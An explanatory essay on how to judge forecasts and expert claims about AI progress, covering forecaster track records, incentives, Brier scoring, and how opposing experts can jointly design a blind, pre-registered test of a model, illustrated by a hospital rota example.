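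Todd's method makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast that AI will score 32% by December is proved wrong as soon as a model scores 50%, but a forecast of 99% can't be proved wrong until December is over. An October review will therefore catch many forecasts that were too low and few that were too high. Todd's own forecast that leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but it could not yet be scored. This bias can't explain errors as large as the ones in mathematics, but it is a reason to score the same forecasts again in January.

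Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, already higher than Todd's forecast for 2026, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low for a test of simple computer use (60% against 72.6%) and 20 points too low for Cybench, a hacking test.

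The institute's panel was still struggling to keep up with AI progress in 2026. In April and May, the institute asked the panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model at the start of the survey could handle 1.5-hour tasks, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

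Forecasters haven't always erred in this direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an older survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged the scientists "just right" overall. Famous predictions have often been too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

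The ledger and Todd's view of company leaders conflict less than they seem to. The ledger collects the most publicized predictions and counts late ones as misses. Todd considers how late they were, and suggests that what leaders promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. The ledger is more useful to a buyer who needs a feature by March, and Todd's view to someone planning for the next five years.

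### From benchmarks to the economy

Todd correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So did most forecasters, including many who badly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

One reason is that faster work on some tasks leaves the others unchanged. If AI can help with a share f of a job and makes that part s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

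Suppose AI can help with half of a job. Making that half ten times as fast makes the whole job 1.82 times as fast, and making it 100 times as fast makes the whole job 1.98 times as fast. In this example, a forecaster who overestimated AI's speed by a factor of ten would overestimate the speed of the whole job by only 9%.

The share of the job that AI can help with matters much more. If AI could help with 90% of it, a tenfold speedup on that part would make the whole job 5.3 times as fast. To predict the economic effect, a forecaster has to know which tasks AI will take over, how soon employers will reorganize around it, and whether customers want more of what it produces. The forecaster can learn little about any of this from FrontierMath scores.

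A good record of predicting economic effects may not last. Someone who has predicted "no large effect" every year will have been right so far, but would have made the same prediction even if a large effect were about to begin.

In Anthropic's surveys, the public and the company's staff had very different expectations of AI. The company used its own economic model to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if each person's answers were right. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. These figures depend on the model's assumptions as well as the answers, and nobody in either group had to predict GDP directly.

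Experts can also agree on a measurement and disagree about its consequences. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) gave eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters hypothetical results and asked how much progress would speed up and how society would change. METR ran the study because people still disagreed about what measured abilities in AI research would mean. Some think automating this research would transform the economy, and others doubt it.

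The same caution applies to forecasts made by AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions. It adds that researchers still need to learn how much their performance drops on less familiar questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Why some disagreements last

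The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk. It organized an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 superforecasters and domain experts with opposing views worked together to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds.

Josh Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other. Of the cruxes the researchers found that would be settled by 2030, one of the best was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

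The groups were closer on a longer timescale. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause severe harm, including extinction, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might happen and how severe it might be. The discussions took place before most of the progress that Todd describes, so the same people might give different answers today.

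Current arguments about capabilities have a similar structure. Todd attributes rapid progress to larger initial training runs, further training by trial and error, more reasoning time, and better software for agents. Todd argued in 2025 that all four would keep driving progress through 2028, and so far they have. Todd still expected most of the economy to continue "pretty much as normal for a while".

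Marcus, by contrast, is skeptical because he doubts that the models are robust in open-ended work. Proofs of famous theorems don't refute this, because a mathematician or a program can check a proof, while few people can quickly check a business plan. But the proofs are evidence against the further conclusion, drawn from the lack of robustness, that AI would not make major discoveries.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different skeptical argument, about the economy. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to change how they worked. They expect people and institutions to limit the speed of change even as AI's abilities improve. This position fits the past 18 months better than the claim that progress in AI has stalled.

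Todd, Narayanan and Kapoor could all have predicted the mathematics results and the quiet labor market without contradicting themselves. To find out who is right, someone would have to ask them forecasting questions they would answer differently, such as whether US GDP will grow by more than 5% in any year before 2031.

### Incentives on both sides

Vendors want to sell their products, and their employees may own shares. A well-known skeptic can lose readers, speaking invitations and a reputation by changing sides. An evaluator can allow for these incentives by asking how likely each person would be to give the same opinion if it were false.

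Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a product is good and hears one opinion from someone with these invented habits:

| Who gives the opinion | Chance of praise if it is good | Chance of praise if it is poor | Belief after praise | Belief after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's employee | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Independent tester | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Well-known critic | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |

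The employee's praise and the critic's complaint barely change the manager's belief, because both were likely whether or not the model was good. If the employee admits a fault or the critic is impressed, the manager should take it as seriously as the tester's verdict. For example, Marcus's praise of GPT-6 Astra as impressive was better evidence than similar praise from OpenAI.

Incentives are sometimes less obvious. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute had made superforecasters sound too "bullish" about when AI would beat the institute's forecasting benchmark. The company benefits if human forecasters remain valuable, and the institute benefits if its benchmark gets attention. Readers can avoid relying on either by comparing the institute's summary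 with its full report, as the company recommends.

### What to ask an expert

The manager should first ask each expert which model they last used, when, and for what. A critic may be describing a free chatbot from a year ago, and an admirer may be describing a demonstration that the developer prepared. If either hasn't tried a current model on work like the hospital's, the manager can give them access to one and ten rotas to try it on before asking for an opinion.

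Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, handled an old opinion well. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) quotes that claim, says it was probably true at the time, and explains why it no longer was. Because the original claim had a date and named a particular ability, readers can see what changed. De Neufville also disclosed having worked with an AI forecasting company.

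Next, the manager should ask both experts for probabilities on the same dated predictions. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose these are the results after six months:

| Prediction | Enthusiast | Skeptic | Happened? |
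|---|---|---|---|
| The next version gets at least 90% of ordinary rotas right | 90% | 30% | Yes |
| It gets at least 95% of overtime calculations right | 80% | 30% | Yes |
| Ward managers spend half as long on rotas | 80% | 20% | No |
| The hospital spends less on agency nurses | 70% | 10% | No |

The enthusiast scores 0.295 and the skeptic 0.258, so both do slightly worse than someone who says 50% every time. But on the two predictions about the model's abilities, the enthusiast scores 0.025 and the skeptic 0.49. On the two about the hospital, the enthusiast scores 0.565 and the skeptic 0.025. If this pattern continued over many more predictions, the manager should trust the enthusiast about what the next model will do and the skeptic about how much money it will save.

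Most experts won't have a record on hospital staffing, so the manager will have to look at predictions they have already published. The manager should collect all of them, including the ones nobody quotes, because one can't tell from Schmidt's correct forecast about mathematics how many of his others failed. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes this easy by listing nine forecasts that its publishers have promised to grade next year. An expert who has never made a prediction that could fail may still be right, but the manager has no record to check.

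The manager can also choose a contract that depends less on whose forecast is right. Suppose the enthusiast gives a 70% chance that a much better system will be available within two years, and the skeptic gives 20%. A two-year contract with an option to renew may cost a little more per year, but it lets the hospital see whether a better system has arrived before deciding whether to renew.

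## Designing a test that both sides accept

The hospital manager's two experts agree that the model can draw up ordinary rotas. They disagree about emergencies such as a flu outbreak or a flooded ward, when staff have to change wards at short notice. The skeptic predicts that the model will produce a workable plan in at most 60% of such cases, and the enthusiast predicts at least 80%. If either of them designs the test alone, the other will probably find fault with the result.

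They could design it together. An adversarial collaboration is a study that people with opposing views plan jointly, after agreeing how to read the results. For the two experts, it could work like this:

| Step | What happens | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | The experts write down their predictions and what each possible score will mean | Good evidence that people reinterpret results afterwards |
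| Share the writing | Each expert writes 75 of the 150 cases | Mostly argument |
| Hand over control | The manager acts as arbiter, fixes the prompts, runs the model and keeps the records | Advice from people who have done it |
| Grade blind | Ward managers grade the plans without knowing who or what wrote them | Experiments in which labels changed ratings |
| Analyze | The manager runs every analysis that both experts consider reasonable | Good evidence that analysts' choices change results |
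| Follow up | Each expert may propose one more test | Experience from a few projects |

There seems to be no experiment comparing the whole procedure with ordinary testing, so the case for it rests on the separate steps.

### Why the experts should commit themselves first

In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When that result came in, she needed only minutes to explain why it fitted her theory after all. Kahneman, who joked that an unwelcome result made people 15 IQ points cleverer, did the same when Treisman designed a test of his view.

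Kahneman argues that before people know how a test turned out, they reason forward from their theory and rarely think of the small change that would reconcile it with an unfavorable result. Once they know the result, they can work backward to that change. They can therefore be sincere both when they accept a test and when they reject its result. A written prediction lets everyone else see this happen, though it doesn't prevent it.

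Kahneman later tried a more formal version with Ralph Hertwig, a critic of his work, and Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they studied a puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Some people estimated how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and others estimated how many are "bank tellers and active feminists". The second number can't be higher than the first, but the average estimate for it was higher.

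Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance, because Linda sounds like a feminist. Hertwig suspected some people read "and" as adding the two groups together, as in "friends and colleagues". Both accepted "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" as a clearer wording. Hertwig predicted this wording would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted it wouldn't.

| Other groups people had to estimate | Bank tellers | Both, worded with "and" | Both, worded with "and are" |
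|---|---|---|---|
| One (experiment 1) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None (experiment 2) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five (experiment 3) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favored Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed dropping the extra question, and the error disappeared with the clearer wording, as he had predicted. When Kahneman proposed adding several questions, the error returned. Nobody had expected the clearer wording to work only when people had nothing else to estimate. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people don't always judge by resemblance, but they still disagreed about why the results came out as they did. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists a 2021 study that reproduced the error in the Linda problem but found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

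Mellers and colleagues advise opponents to accept in advance that the initial study will be inconclusive, and to let each side propose another. They also recommend that the arbiter control the data and be free to publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. They presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already used a similar one.

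### How often people change their minds

Penn Today's *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* describes a project run by Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock that helps scientists with competing views design joint studies. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 people from 13 collaborations how theirs had gone. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. No one said the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own.

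These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied had finished a collaboration or nearly had. The study also relied on participants' memories instead of measuring their beliefs before and after collaborating. Still, 27 of the 29 respondents said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

Participants often learned something even when nobody changed sides. One team found that its own choice of analysis had partly caused the contradiction it was trying to explain. An arbiter of several projects thought both sides had perhaps been exaggerating beforehand. A large collaboration on two theories of consciousness also ended without an outright winner, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023).

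Kahneman argued that such studies are useful because onlookers can see whether a theory's defenders are improving it or only protecting it. The hospital manager is also an onlooker, so the test can help with the decision about the software even if neither expert changes their mind.

### Few collaborations have tested language models

Adversarial collaborations on what language models can do are rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk brought opponents together to compare forecasts, not to test a model. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help organize a dispute between psychologists, but the dispute was not about the models.

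The closest example may be *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, wrote it with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together. The essay reports that members of the two camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and failed to find any. Both camps thought AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They disagreed about how much that would reveal about real work, and said they were still developing measures that could distinguish their views.

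Opponents can agree on a prediction and both be wrong. The essay also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction.

First Proof, a series of tests of AI on research mathematics, has many of the same safeguards, though it wasn't designed by opponents. In its first round, anyone could submit answers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that people picked some of the company's answers as the best of a few attempts. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves. They used ten problems whose solutions nobody had published, gave each system one attempt of up to 24 hours, and barred the problems' authors from working for AI companies from March to September. Expert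 referees graded the 39 solutions. Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one of the four systems.

### Writing the cases and drawing the line

Each expert will probably write cases that suit their own prediction. Kahneman believed that researchers do this without realizing it, because they choose experiments they expect to support them. If each expert writes half the cases, neither can complain that the other chose them all. Each should also check the other's cases for mistakes, and the manager should settle any dispute. The test won't show how often the model would succeed on the wards, because the cases aren't a random sample of real emergencies.

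Once the cases are final, the experts confirm their predictions for the whole set. With 150 cases, the standard error (the margin of error used earlier, divided by 1.96) is 4.0 points if the true success rate is 60% and 3.3 points if it is 80%. The experts set the threshold halfway between these rates, at 70%, so 105 or more workable plans support the enthusiast's prediction. The model has about a 0.7% chance of reaching 105 if its true rate is 60%, and about a 0.1% chance of falling short if it is 80%.

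This assumes that success on one case says nothing about success on another. Suppose instead that the experts save time by writing 30 emergencies with five variations each. If the model misunderstands an emergency, it may fail all five. Related cases multiply the square of the standard error by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group.

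| Relation within each group of five | Standard error at 60% and 80% | Wrong verdict if the true rate is 60% | Wrong verdict if the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 4.0 and 3.3 points | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Moderate (r = 0.3) | 5.9 and 4.8 points | About 5% | About 2% |
| Complete (r = 1) | 8.9 and 7.3 points | 18% | 6% |

If the cases within each group are moderately related, 150 cases provide about as much information as 68 unrelated ones. If they are completely related, 150 cases provide only as much as 30. The experts should therefore write 150 separate emergencies or account for the groups when they calculate the margin of error.

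They also need to agree what a score between 60% and 80% means. If the true rate were 60%, the model would solve 101 or more unrelated cases less than 5% of the time. If it were 80%, it would solve 111 or fewer less than 5% of the time. That suggests these readings:

| Workable plans out of 150 | Agreed reading |
|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | The skeptic's prediction survives and the enthusiast's fails |
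| 101 to 104 | Both predictions fail, but the skeptic's is closer |
| 105 to 111 | Both predictions fail, but the enthusiast's is closer |
| 112 or more | The enthusiast's prediction survives and the skeptic's fails |

The manager can also state what the hospital will do in each case. After a middling score, for example, the hospital might use the model's emergency plans only when a senior manager has approved them.

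People who haven't agreed on how to interpret a test result can draw very different conclusions from it. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model in First Proof's second round got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. Nature reported that the models had fallen short of top mathematicians, though First Proof hadn't asked any mathematician to attempt all ten problems in a day. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating the seven solved problems as one system's 70% score, because they combine the successes of four systems.

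### Hiding who wrote the answer

A program can check whether an emergency plan breaks a rule on rest, but people have to judge whether it would work on a ward. Their judgment may change if they know that a model wrote it. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024) that readers rated poems lower when told that AI had written them than when told that a person had, regardless of who had actually written them. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Tiffany Zhu and colleagues found that people couldn't tell human and AI texts apart without labels, but strongly preferred texts labeled as human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

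These were largely matters of taste, and labels may have less effect on judgments of whether a proof is correct. Labels can also work in AI's favor. People relied more on numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Blind scoring, in which graders don't know who or what produced an answer, protects against both biases.

A test that both sides accept can be hard to arrange when few people are qualified to grade it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who had written those papers graded the agents' submissions and firmly rejected both. These graders understood the questions extremely well, but they knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach.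 Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases but did not measure them.

Ordinary blind review has problems too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a leading AI conference reviewed the same papers and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Someone repeating the agent study could ask other specialists in the same topic to grade the agent's paper and the human one, with the names removed from both.

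First Proof gave each solution a random animal name, so referees didn't know which system had produced it. This blinding prevents favoritism between systems, but not a bias for or against AI in general, because every solution came from AI. It also doesn't make referees agree. To build a test for proof-checking programs, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) dropped one weak system's solutions and kept only the remaining solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30.

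The hospital manager can ask experienced ward managers to write plans for the same emergencies, then mix their plans with the model's. Someone should put all the plans into one format, since the model's style could reveal which ones it wrote. Three other ward managers then grade each plan against a short list of questions, such as whether every ward has a senior nurse. After grading, they guess which plans the model wrote. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the hospital manager should say so when reporting the scores.

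### Running every reasonable analysis

Competent people can get different answers from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from slightly lower than for lighter-skinned players to almost three times as high. Neither the teams' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the differences. An unexpected result therefore doesn't prove that the analyst was biased.

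The experts' test also involves choices. Suppose that the model solves 108 of the 150 cases if a plan passes when at least two of the three graders approve it. Ten of those passes were split decisions. The model ran out of time on six other cases, which count as failures. The experts also discover that eight cases contained mistakes, three of which the model had passed unanimously and five of which it had failed for reasons other than time. The manager can calculate the score in eight ways:

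| Cases included | Two of three graders approve | All three approve |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| Without the timeouts | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| Without the faulty cases | 73.9% | 66.9% |
| Without either | 77.2% | 69.9% |

The verdict depends on the grading standard. The score stays above 70% under one standard and below it under the other, however the experts handle timeouts and faulty cases. If they agreed beforehand to grade by majority vote, the official score is 72%, and both predictions are wrong, though the enthusiast's is closer. But the manager now knows that graders disagreed about some plans, and can find out why before relying on those plans.

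Counting the analyses that favor each side can mislead, because someone could add ten slightly different versions of a favorable one. The experts should therefore agree on the list of analyses before they see any scores.

### Slow tests and disputes that change the subject

Joint studies take longer to set up than ordinary ones, and models change quickly. Kahneman and Treisman took eight years to publish the experiments they had argued about. First Proof was much faster. It announced its second round in March 2026 and published the results in June, but by October there was a third round with newer systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the third round, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The problems and scoring had changed since the second round, so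 the results don't measure exactly how much AI improved in those four months.

The hospital's experts can save time by keeping their cases private and reusing them, with the same grading rules, to test new models. They should run the cases only through a service that promises not to store them or train on them.

A compromise can also produce a test that neither side cares about. Suppose the enthusiast wants the model to use the hospital's scheduling software, and the skeptic wants the test to include emergencies that develop over a week. If they settle on short cases without software, the enthusiast can dismiss a low score and the skeptic can dismiss a high one. Before running the test, the manager should ask each of them what score would change their mind. If either says "none", they need a different test, or two tests, each meeting one side's conditions.

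The two sides can also disagree about definitions, such as whether producing workable plans counts as planning. In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, McQueen and Müller (2026) propose a procedure for disputes that experiments can't easily resolve. The two sides first agree on what kind of argument would change their views. Before raising objections, the critic has to state and defend the strongest version of the opposing view, under its supporter's supervision. The collaboration succeeds only if the supporter has to revise the view, or answers an objection with a new argument that leaves the view unchanged.

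McQueen and Müller developed this procedure from two of their own projects, so there is little evidence of how well it works for other people. It could help researchers who want to know what planning is.

### A short version for one person

Someone working alone can follow most of the protocol. Suppose a ward manager doubts that a model can write clear discharge instructions. The manager writes down a prediction, then asks a colleague who likes the model to do the same and to supply 20 of the 40 test cases. If no such colleague is available, the manager can write those 20 cases, choosing ones the model seems likely to handle well.

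The manager chooses the prompt and the grading questions before the test, then runs each case through the model once. The manager asks someone else to mix the model's instructions with ones that nurses wrote and to remove the names. After grading them all, the manager calculates the score under two or three reasonable rules and allows one follow-up test to check an excuse for the result.

A test with 40 cases is much less reliable than one with 150. With 40 cases and the line at 70%, a model whose true success rate is 60% would pass about 13% of the time, and one whose true rate is 80% would fail about 4% of the time. If the score is close to the line, the manager should test more cases before deciding, up to a larger total set in the original plan.
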